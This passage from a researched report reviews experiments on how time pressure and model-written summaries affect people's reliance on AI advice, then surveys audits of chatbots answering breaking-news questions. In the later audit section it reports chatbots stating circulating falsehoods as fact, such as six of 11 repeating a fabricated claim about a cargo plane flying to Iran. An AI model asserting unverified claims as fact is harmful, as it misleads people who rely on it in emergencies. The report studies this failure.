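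In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of cases in which a participant agreed with the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. Among people who saw the advice at the start, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.13). However, people who had worked with the timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which made the blocks without timers a flawed comparison.

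In the second experiment, 316 people each had the timers either for the whole 20-minute session or not at all. This time, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008) among people who saw the advice at the start, but only from 36% to 44% among those who had to commit to an answer first. The pathologists also worked both with and without a countdown, so the habit of hurrying may have carried over in that study too and made the effect of time pressure look smaller than it was.

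Under the timers, people who saw the advice at the start followed bad advice 18 percentage points more often, but their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The AI gave bad advice on about 40% of patients, so the increase affected only about 7 patients in 100, and some of those still got a medicine that partly worked. Time pressure lowered scores far more among people without advice, from an average of 0.66 to 0.51.

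Hurried people with advice took 41 seconds per patient, compared with 76 for unhurried people. Based on their speed and accuracy, they would have earned roughly 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with about 14 for hurried people without advice and about 12 for unhurried people with it. Following the AI quickly was a good strategy for treating as many aliens as possible, but it would be a bad one if a single wrong medicine could kill someone.

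Swaroop and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023), in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Cao's group shortened the time before and after the advice separately. People did not consistently rely more on the AI when they had less time before their first answer, and they usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice. The results also depended on the task.

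### Why the results differ

Most of these results would make sense if hurried people take the quickest route to an answer. When the AI's recommendation is already on the screen, accepting it is quickest, so overreliance rises. When people have already given their own answer, keeping it is quickest, so reliance on the AI falls or rises only a little. Opening a chatbot, typing a question and reading the reply all take time, so when people have to do this to get advice, a deadline doesn't clearly raise or lower reliance. No experiment has varied all these arrangements at once, so this explanation is an inference from separate studies, but it accounts for the differences better than the alternatives.

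The harshness of the deadline doesn't seem to explain why overreliance rose in only one of the puzzle and alien experiments. The two deadlines did about equal harm to people working without help, who lost 14 percentage points of accuracy in one experiment and 0.15 of a point per patient in the other. But a mild deadline may explain why the pathologists' reliance changed so little. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, and the ten-second countdown made their unaided estimates only about 13% less accurate.

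Differences in AI quality don't explain the pattern either, because all three AIs gave a good answer in only about 50% to 60% of cases. Rice's experiments with older aids showed that whether following advice more is harmful depends heavily on the aid's quality, but the studies of these three AIs did not vary accuracy along with the deadline.

Anchoring may also affect how much hurried people rely on AI advice. People often start from the first figure they see and adjust it until it seems plausible, and under time pressure they may stop adjusting too soon. The starting point is whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues expected anchoring to work this way, and they cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which more time helped people move away from an AI's prediction. However, Rosbach and colleagues mention a study of consumers' price judgements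 in which time pressure made no significant difference to anchoring.

Reliance may depend more on who is using the AI than on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands of experience, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. On that estimate, someone with under five years' experience would rely on the AI about 0.18 more than someone with over 15, a difference three times the effect of the countdown. The estimate is shaky because only two participants had under five years' experience. In the alien experiment, people who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without the timers, although personality questionnaires barely predicted who would overrely. Among Shaw and Nave's participants, those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, and the deadline did not noticeably change that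 relationship. So even when the average effect of time pressure is zero or 0.06, some people may defer almost every time while others hardly use the AI at all.

Real emergencies combine short time with high stakes, and the stakes may also change how people treat advice. Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith studied this by asking online workers to judge whether reviews were spam. The first version of their paper, subtitled *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), reported that people used the AI's advice more appropriately when they had more money to lose. A later version, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covered time limits as well as financial incentives, and found that people used the advice better or worse depending on the kind of pressure and whether the AI came with an explanation. This revised conclusion is a good reason not to assume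 that high stakes will make an official more careful.

### How far volunteers can stand for officials and traders

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. Swaroop's volunteers prescribed for imaginary aliens and received $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. The pathologists were real experts doing a familiar task, but they were unpaid, no patient depended on their answers, and they lacked the background information that normally comes with a sample. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them less careful than at work. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar caution from Shaw, who regards the puzzles as a clear demonstration of the phenomenon but not a description of how people use AI elsewhere.

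The experiments also set a different kind of deadline from those people face at work. Each question had its own timer. In Shaw and Nave's second study, a puzzle counted as wrong if the time ran out, while the timer in the alien study was only a prompt to hurry. A pathologist with a pile of samples to finish by the end of the day can spend longer on a hard one by hurrying the easy ones. An official in a flood may not know how long she has, but she can sometimes gain time with a partial decision, such as getting the buses loaded before she chooses a road. None of the experiments gave people an option like that, so the results may exaggerate how much a deadline forces people to choose between following the AI and guessing.

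In other respects the experiments may understate the danger. Participants could check the AI's advice without outside help, because the bat-and-ball puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, the aliens' treatment rules were on the screen, and the essay writers studied by Zhi and colleagues had all their documents in front of them. An official who needs to know whether a road is flooded, or a trader who needs to know whether a rumour about a bank is true, has to find someone who knows. If hurried people miss errors they could catch in a minute on their own, they will probably do no better with errors that take a phone call to catch.

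The AIs in the experiments were also wrong far more often than any tool that an agency or trading desk would keep using. Frequent errors may make people suspicious, but someone whose tool has been right 95 times out of 100 has much less reason to look closely. Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency with older automation this way. Following a tool that accurate would usually be the right decision, but its occasional errors might be harder to catch than those planted in the experiments.

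Traders and emergency officials may respond differently to AI advice. A trader often sees a profit or loss within minutes, and in a third study by Shaw and Nave, small payments combined with immediate feedback made people reject wrong answers more often. Market prices are noisier feedback than being told an answer is incorrect, because a trade based on a false report can still make money. But a trader still has many more chances to learn when a tool fails than a county emergency official does.

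The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to either group. The effect of seeing the advice before or after making a choice seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on what is quickest to do and not on the stakes or the subject. An official who chooses a road before reading the model's page may, under time pressure, defend her choice and dismiss a correct warning that the road is flooded. If she reads the page first, the recommended road is the quickest answer available, which puts her in much the same position as the volunteers who followed bad advice most often.

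## What happens to checking and confidence when the model writes the analysis?

The duty officer's page is harder to reject than the single answers in the experiments with tumour cells, puzzles and aliens, because a story about a broken embankment connects its claims and she may accept most of them without noticing. Experiments with model-written answers suggest that people who use a language model from the start go back to the sources less often, and that readers are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Most of this evidence comes from people who had no deadline. One experiment varied the deadline, but the researchers noticed no mistakes by its model.

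### Ten or thirty minutes to decide about a town's water

In that experiment, Zhi and colleagues asked 393 participants to act as members of a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept, and write an essay explaining their reasons.

They had seven documents to work from: a map of the contaminated areas, a leaked company estimate of the clean-up costs, a newspaper report of a stormy public meeting, a campaign group's pamphlet, a government brochure about the chemical, a resolution by the chemical workers' union, and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Some supported the offer and some opposed it.

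In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average, so the ten-minute limit put participants under pressure and the thirty-minute limit gave them time to spare. The model was GPT-4o, which had all seven documents and no internet access. People with early or late access could use it for only a third of their time, or three minutes and twenty seconds under the ten-minute limit.

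An essay earned a point for each argument that matched a list of valid ones, each reference to a document, and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for each fabrication, repeated argument or writing error. Another language model marked the essays. One of the researchers marked a sample by hand, and those marks matched the model's about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument.

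| | Model early | Model throughout | Model late | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Trustworthiness judged correctly, 10 minutes | 28.5% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
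| Trustworthiness judged correctly, 30 minutes | 37.7% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 44.3% |

The effect of having the model early, late or not at all depended on the time limit (p < 0.001 for the interaction). With ten minutes, the only statistically significant differences in essay scores were between people who had the model from the start and people who got it late, so this does not show that having a model beats having none when time is short. The late group scored lowest, and 38% of them said they had made little or no use of the model.

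The officer can either use the page or read only the reports, so the most relevant comparison for her is with the people who had no model. The early group scored 1.05 points higher than that group. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a standard error of about 0.6 for that difference, so it could be due to chance. When people had thirty minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly.

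Combining groups makes the reversal look more reliable. At ten minutes, people who had the model from the start (early or throughout) scored about 1.3 points higher than people who began alone (late or never). At thirty minutes, they scored about 1.2 points lower. Each difference is about three times its standard error. However, without the late group, which did poorly, the ten-minute lead shrinks to 0.9 points and again could be due to chance.

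The essay score also counts some things that wouldn't help in a flood. With ten minutes, the early group made an average of 3.72 valid arguments, compared with 3.03 for people without the model. This difference accounts for about two thirds of the early group's lead. The rest came from other parts of the score, including the penalty for writing errors, which a language model can easily reduce by correcting someone's spelling, without improving their decision.

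### Where the extra twenty minutes went

People without the model scored 3.0 points higher with thirty minutes than with ten. The gain was only 1.2 points for people who had the model throughout, and 0.7 for those who had it early. To find out why, Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the model's replies to that person. People without the model made about two more such arguments with thirty minutes than with ten, while people who had it from the start made hardly any more.

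People who had the model throughout and thirty minutes to work saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies but used only 4.4 in their essays, including any they found themselves. The early group lost the model after ten minutes and then had twenty minutes alone with the documents, as much time alone as the late group had. Yet their essays contained few arguments that the model had not already given them.

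The participants did not use the time they saved to examine the evidence. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the model's first replies anchored them, so they stopped looking for other ideas. Or they may have seen no reason to go on once they had a decent essay. The researchers mention no bonus for better work, and someone deciding whether to send buses into a flood would have more reason to keep looking.

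The records of which documents people opened support this. With thirty minutes, people who had the model throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it. The gap was smaller with ten minutes, when few people had time to go back to the sources.

Memory followed a similar pattern. With ten minutes, every group recalled the main idea of only about two of the seven documents. With thirty minutes, people without the model recalled about three, while those who had it throughout still recalled two. The model didn't noticeably harm memory with ten minutes, but only because people remembered so little without it. For the officer, this would matter if her superior rang at 2:20 and asked about something the page had left out.

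Participants also had to label each document as trustworthy, mixed or untrustworthy. Random guessing would get a third right, and with ten minutes no group did much better. With thirty minutes, people who had the model throughout judged 34% correctly, compared with 44% for people without it. Zhi and colleagues warn that the effect is modest. They also counted "I didn't read this" as a wrong answer, so a low score may partly reflect documents people didn't read.

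In the critical thinking questionnaire, people rated how well they reasoned, not how likely their decision was to be right. The task had no single right decision, so these ratings can't show whether their confidence was justified.

### Why an accurate model hides the cost of not checking

Zhi and colleagues found that the model never misrepresented a document or cited the wrong one in their tests, though they acknowledge that an unusual question might have produced an error. Participants who skipped the documents therefore missed some arguments but were unlikely to pick up a false claim from the model. The experiment shows that people looked at less of the evidence, but it does not show what happens when the model is wrong.

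Some participants tried to check what the model told them. Among those who had ten minutes and the model throughout, the most common approach, at 28%, was to use the model to confirm facts and clear up uncertainties. Asking a model to confirm its own summary does not verify it, but the replies linked to the documents, so participants could have checked claims against their sources.

In an experiment with car buyers by Spatharioti and colleagues, people using a language model took about 1.6 minutes and made 1.9 queries per comparison, while people using ordinary search took 3.4 minutes and made 2.5 queries. The two groups were about equally accurate on the four easy comparisons, at 95% with the model and 92% with search. On the fifth, where the model tended to err, its users' accuracy fell to 47%.

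Of the 51 people using the model, 24 (47%) chose the correct car, but this figure makes people seem better at catching errors than they were. All 24 had received accurate information from the model. The other 27 got a wrong answer from it, and all of them chose the wrong car.

How people phrased their questions mattered. Among those who asked only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate replies. Breaking the problem into parts seems to have helped them avoid the error rather than detect it. The officer might do better to ask separately about the road, the embankment and the gauge than to ask what is happening and what to do. This is only a guess, because the participants chose how to ask and the model was GPT-3.5.

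People using ordinary search had to do more of the work themselves, but they also had more chances to notice a mistake. Search results show several sources together, so someone who sees two different figures for the same car has a reason to check. The model gave one answer, with no sign that another figure existed. In a second experiment, colour-coding the model's doubtful figures led more people to ask again.

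Still, 27 people and one awkward comparison are not enough to estimate how often people follow a model's errors. Participants received a flat $4, so mistakes didn't reduce their pay. They rated their experience with the model 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search. They had good reasons to prefer the model, since it halved their work and was usually right, but using it gave them no sign of which answer they should have checked.

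### How a written account changes what people check

When the model turned forty reports into the officer's page, it left out most of the material, settled disagreements between witnesses, proposed a cause and gave her a story to fit later reports into. Each of these changes could affect what she checks, but the evidence for some of these effects is much better than for others.

**Selecting the evidence.** Zhi and colleagues measured part of this effect. People who had the model from the start opened fewer documents and, when they had more time, added few arguments that weren't in its replies. But the study did not test whether people would notice if the model left out an important fact. We can therefore only infer that the officer would miss the care home because the model left it out, though this is likely if she opens fewer reports.

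**Hiding disagreement.** The page left out the patrol's report, so the officer doesn't know that the sources disagree about the embankment. In the experiment, people who had the model throughout judged trustworthiness less well, which suggests that they paid less attention to who was making each claim. However, the experiment didn't test what happens when a summary hides a conflict between sources.

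There is also evidence that a model can reveal disagreement. Zhi and colleagues measured how one-sided each essay was by the difference between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. Among people given thirty minutes, those who got the model late wrote about as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were less one-sided (3.4 compared with 4.4).

One participant had already written an essay when the chatbot became available, and asked it whether the city should accept the company's $19 million. The chatbot listed reasons for and against accepting, and the participant added some of the benefits to the essay. Eight people in that group who had given only arguments against the offer later added an average of about two arguments in favour, which the model had also mentioned.

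With ten minutes, this benefit largely disappeared, and people who got the model late added less than one argument on average once they had it. Having the model from the start didn't make hurried essays more one-sided for their length. In all four groups, the difference between arguments for and against was about four fifths of the total number of arguments. So the evidence doesn't support a general claim that model-written text narrows people's views. A reply that sets out both sides may have the opposite effect to a page that reports one version as fact.

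**Supplying a cause.** Once the page has explained the jump in the lower gauge, the officer has less reason to consider other causes, such as the dam. If she checks anything, she will probably check whether the embankment broke. Confirming that it did would make her more confident in the page's explanation, even if the explanation was wrong.

This step is an inference, because Okumura's experiments measured whether models mention rival explanations, not whether readers think of them. A direct test would give people the same facts with and without a stated cause and count how many looked for another cause. The essay and car experiments did neither of these things.

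The model's page can also affect how the officer interprets later reports. At 2:14 a second patrol radios that the embankment is standing. If she had read the forty reports, she would count this as the second report that the embankment is intact. After reading the page, which left out the first patrol's report, she may assume that the second patrol is looking at the wrong stretch of river. She could make this mistake without trusting the model blindly, because she now expects a breach, just as the crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack and saw one.

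The closest measurement is that the early group developed few arguments of their own after losing the model. But they had all their documents from the start, and no new report contradicted what they had read. A proper test would have to reveal the evidence in stages, as happens in a live event, and measure whether people revise a model-written account more slowly than a list of the same reports.

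### Measuring whether confidence is justified

How much the officer checks will depend partly on how sure she feels, since someone who is nearly certain has little reason to use her only phone call to verify. Researchers can measure whether such confidence is justified if people state it as a probability and someone later finds out whether they were right.

A common measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write a person's confidence in each claim as a number p between 0 and 1, and let o be 1 if the claim proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. The Brier score is the average of

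(p − o)².

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Because the formula squares the error, being very confident and wrong raises the score far more than being mildly confident and wrong.

Suppose a reader feels 90% sure of every claim on a page, and 70% of them are right. Each correct claim contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her Brier score is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

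Someone who knew nothing and answered "50%" every time would also score 0.25. Of the claims she believed, 70% were right, but her overconfidence cancelled the advantage of knowing that most of them were. If she had felt 70% sure, she would have scored 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy.

Being 70% sure of every claim gives her a Brier score of 0.21, but it doesn't help her choose what to check. Suppose instead that out of 100 claims, she is 90% sure of 60 and 40% sure of the other 40. If 54 of the first group and 16 of the second are right, she is still perfectly calibrated and overall accuracy is still 70%. But her Brier score improves to 0.15, and she knows to start with the 40 doubtful claims. Researchers call this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and it may matter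 more than calibration for someone with time for only one phone call.

### What readers think the model knows

Language models often have some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, but their text may not convey it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered the multiple-choice questions, which covered academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered the trivia questions.

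The researchers also calculated the model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. For trivia, they gave the model its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". Both probabilities come from the calculations a model uses to choose its next piece of text, and chatbot users don't normally see them.

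Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by the gap between confidence and accuracy, not by the Brier score. They sorted answers into bands of similar confidence and averaged the gap across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A reader who feels 90% sure and is right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20. When models explained their answers in their usual style, participants' confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

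That result calls for some caution because the researchers deliberately chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who had found such tools right 80% of the time on ordinary questions would look overconfident here, even though their general impression was reasonable.

The finding on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is harder to dismiss. Steyvers and colleagues measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while participants who read the usual explanations scored only about 0.6. The models' calculations contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations left most of it out.

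Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, the long explanations had a median length of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. Other answers came with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were least confident in the answers with no explanation and most confident in those with long ones. But their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference.

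The officer's page is longer than any of these explanations. If the effect carries over, a full page on the flood would make her surer that the north road is open than a one-line message would, even if both rested on the same patrol report. This extrapolates from quiz questions, which most participants knew too little about to judge for themselves. An officer who knows the river might notice a weak explanation that those participants would miss.

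People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. They selected these responses from existing data, so no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not make their own choices on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Usually they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. The officer might gain more from such a warning because she can radio a patrol. But the model's probabilities might not warn her when its sources are wrong, since it may assign a high probability to a sentence that matches them.

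### How much time people expect a model to save

People can misjudge a model's answer, and they also misjudge how long it will take to get one, which is part of deciding whether to ask. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take, alone and with help. The tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising a long article. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o.

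People expected AI to save them about 69 seconds per task. On average, their time predictions for working alone were almost exact, but tasks with AI took nearly a minute longer than they predicted. Across all tasks, AI did not reliably save time. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. People who used AI often predicted task times no better than people who didn't.

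The model replied in about three seconds, so people spent nearly all their time writing the request and dealing with the answer. On one logic problem, they expected AI to save more than two minutes but took almost two minutes longer with it, apparently because the replies were long and hard to follow. People still found the work easier with AI, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saving effort for saving time.

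These results don't mean that the officer should read all forty reports herself, because the tasks took less than five minutes each and a model can save much more time when there is more to read. In the car experiment, using a model halved the time. Yu and colleagues also excluded wrong and careless answers, so they did not test whether people know when a model is likely to be right. But misjudging the time by one minute matters when only ten are available. If the officer allows two minutes for the page and it takes three, the extra minute will probably come out of the time she had planned for checking.

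### Confidence under a deadline

None of these four groups measured how a deadline affects calibration. Zhi and colleagues imposed deadlines but did not ask people how likely they thought they were to be right. Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities but reported no time limit. Spatharioti and colleagues asked only for an overall rating of reliability at the end. Yu and colleagues studied predictions of time, not accuracy.

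Shaw and Nave came closer, since they recorded confidence and, in their second study, set a deadline. In their first study, which had no deadline, people with the chatbot were right about 51% of the time on average but had an average confidence of 77%, so they were overconfident by about 26 percentage points. People working alone were overconfident by about 19 points. Shaw and Nave also report that using the chatbot raised confidence even when it gave wrong answers, but that doesn't establish that a deadline makes people's confidence less accurate.

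Time pressure may not make people more overconfident, even when it makes them less accurate. The 30-second limit lowered people's unaided accuracy on the puzzles by 14 percentage points. If the reader in the earlier example became less accurate by the same amount, from 70% to 56%, and still felt 90% sure, her Brier score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.36. But people know when they are rushing, so she might feel less sure. If her confidence fell to 76%, she would be no more overconfident than before.

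The self-ratings that Zhi and colleagues collected varied a little with the time limit but hardly at all with access to the model. This may be because people notice the effect of a deadline on their thinking more easily than the effect of a summary. If so, a hurried officer might become less sure of her own reading of the reports but stay just as sure of the model's summary, and so rely on it more even if it is wrong.

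## How do language models perform in breaking news and disasters?

Readers are poor at spotting a model's mistakes, but this matters less if the model makes few of them. Current chatbots with web search answer most factual questions about the day's news correctly. They do much worse when a false claim is circulating, when the question contains a mistake, or when nobody knows the answer yet. All three problems may occur at once in the first hours of a war or a disaster.

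### Why an unfolding event is hard for a model

A model's answers about an unfolding event depend on what its search finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Over 70% of the mistakes with search happened because the chatbot found the wrong page or no relevant page. When it found the right page, it almost always chose the right answer.

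Early in an event, accurate pages may not exist yet, or false ones may outnumber them. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people on social media used a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 to claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had turned off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace. Flightradar24 and the airline, Cargolux, confirmed this. But *The Telegraph* in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had repeated the claim. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that six of 11 chatbots stated the claim as fact six days after it first appeared. Perplexity's automated account on X cited "multiple credible reports".

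Those reports repeated the same misreading of flight data, so they were not independent, and a model that compared them would have found that they agreed. The flight history and an email to Flightradar24 settled the matter, but a chatbot does not send emails to check a claim when it answers a question. Talbot and Olson think chatbots repeat such claims because falsehoods spread widely before accurate reporting appears. This case fits their explanation, but they did not test whether chatbots repeat common falsehoods more often than rare ones.

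Later in an event, the problem may be too many reports. The known death toll of an earthquake rises for days, and every earlier figure stays online. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested chatbots on how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. Journalists found significant problems, not counting poor sourcing, in 47% of the answers, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters asked the chatbots these questions in late May and early June, so the errors outlasted the emergency. Staff at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into one account. In one answer, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

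Chatbots also rarely decline to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions in the broadcasters' study. Refusing is cautious, but explaining what is known and what isn't would often be more useful. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation when the correct answer was "we don't know".

The leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. By subtraction, the share of responses that corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%. Perhaps half of the increase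 from 18% to 35% therefore came from answering everything, assuming the questions they used to refuse were no harder than the rest.

Whether this was an improvement depends on what people do when they get no answer. Our duty officer would probably have radioed a patrol if the model had given her no answer about the north road, whereas a false answer gives her a reason not to.

### What different audits count as a mistake

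The audits in the table below report failure rates from about 4% to 45%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the most recent audit, which the American public broadcaster conducted jointly with NewsGuard.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC reports, put to six chatbots | Choosing the wrong option | 4% to 31%, depending on the chatbot |
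| EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 questions on current affairs, with 2,709 answers from four chatbots | A significant problem of any kind, in a journalist's judgement | 45% (20% for accuracy) |
| Talbot and Olson, June 2025 | Questions about false claims, with 330 answers from 11 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | 28.49% (another 11.51% gave no answer) |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions about false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia | Not correcting the claim | About 25% |

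Suzgun's group got the most encouraging result. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. Only GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, did badly, at 69.0%. The top scores on earlier tests of this kind were roughly 70% to 80%.

However, the duty officer needs answers to open questions, and average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on another day's questions when the chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from five options. BBC reports are also unusually easy for a search engine to find. Accuracy was 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details. They could have the same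 problem with a flood in a district that gets little English-language coverage.

The test also treated the BBC's report as the correct answer, so a chatbot would have scored a point for repeating a figure that the BBC corrected the next morning. The high scores therefore show that chatbots are good at finding and repeating what a reputable outlet has published. They don't measure how chatbots perform when no such outlet has published anything, as with the officer's embankment at ten past two in the morning.

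The broadcasters ran a much broader test, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters judged answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Poor sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the overall figure because 76% of its answers had a significant problem, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing.

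The 20% matters more than the 45% to someone who needs to know whether a road is open. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they compete with chatbots for audiences, and their report called for tighter accountability for AI companies. Even so, they reported that the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later.

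The EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer chatbots still make many mistakes when they write full answers. Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

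NewsGuard's rate measures something different from the other rates, because NewsGuard asks chatbots only about claims it already knows to be false. Its June 2025 audit covered ChatGPT, You.com's Smart Assistant, Grok, Pi, Le Chat, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek. The 28.49% in the table is the share of all the chatbots' answers that repeated a false claim. It doesn't measure how much of what chatbots write about the news is false.

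The rate also changes a lot from month to month. In July 2025, NewsGuard found false claims in 20% of answers, down from 28% in June. Talbot and Olson attribute June's high rate to breaking news, including the war. That is plausible, but NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit, and a few difficult ones can change the result. The rates for single chatbots are even less certain. Claude's rate in August 2025 was 10%, the lowest of the ten chatbots. If each chatbot gave about 30 answers, as in June, three of Claude's were false, and its true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

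NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the same 11 products, which by then included ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested them again on ten false claims in May 2026, but it provides the results only to people who fill in a form.

An invented example shows how far the NewsGuard rate can be from an everyday one. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions about false rumours and 5% of all others. If 5 questions in 100 concern a false rumour, the overall error rate is

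0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.25%.

If half of them do, it is 17.5%. A live event can shift the mix this way because people ask chatbots whether rumours are true. The officer would ask about the embankment because her two callers and the patrol disagreed about it.

Chatbots' mistakes also need to be compared with what people would find without them. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one test question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot rejected the premise. Across the test, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though NPR used a generous standard for the search engines, counting one as failing only if the relevant links on its first page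 offered nothing but false information.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries corrected the false claims most of the time, while those on Microsoft's Bing usually did not. Someone in a hurry who types a question into a search engine may well read only the summary. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. Some of the claims had also been circulating for months, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections for the chatbots to find.

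Links help only readers who open them, and few people seem to. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey often or always clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 4% is a share of all respondents and only about 10% used chatbots for news each week.

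### Grok in a flood and two wars

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to people who tag it on X, so researchers can see what it told thousands of people during an event. They can rarely do this with private chats.

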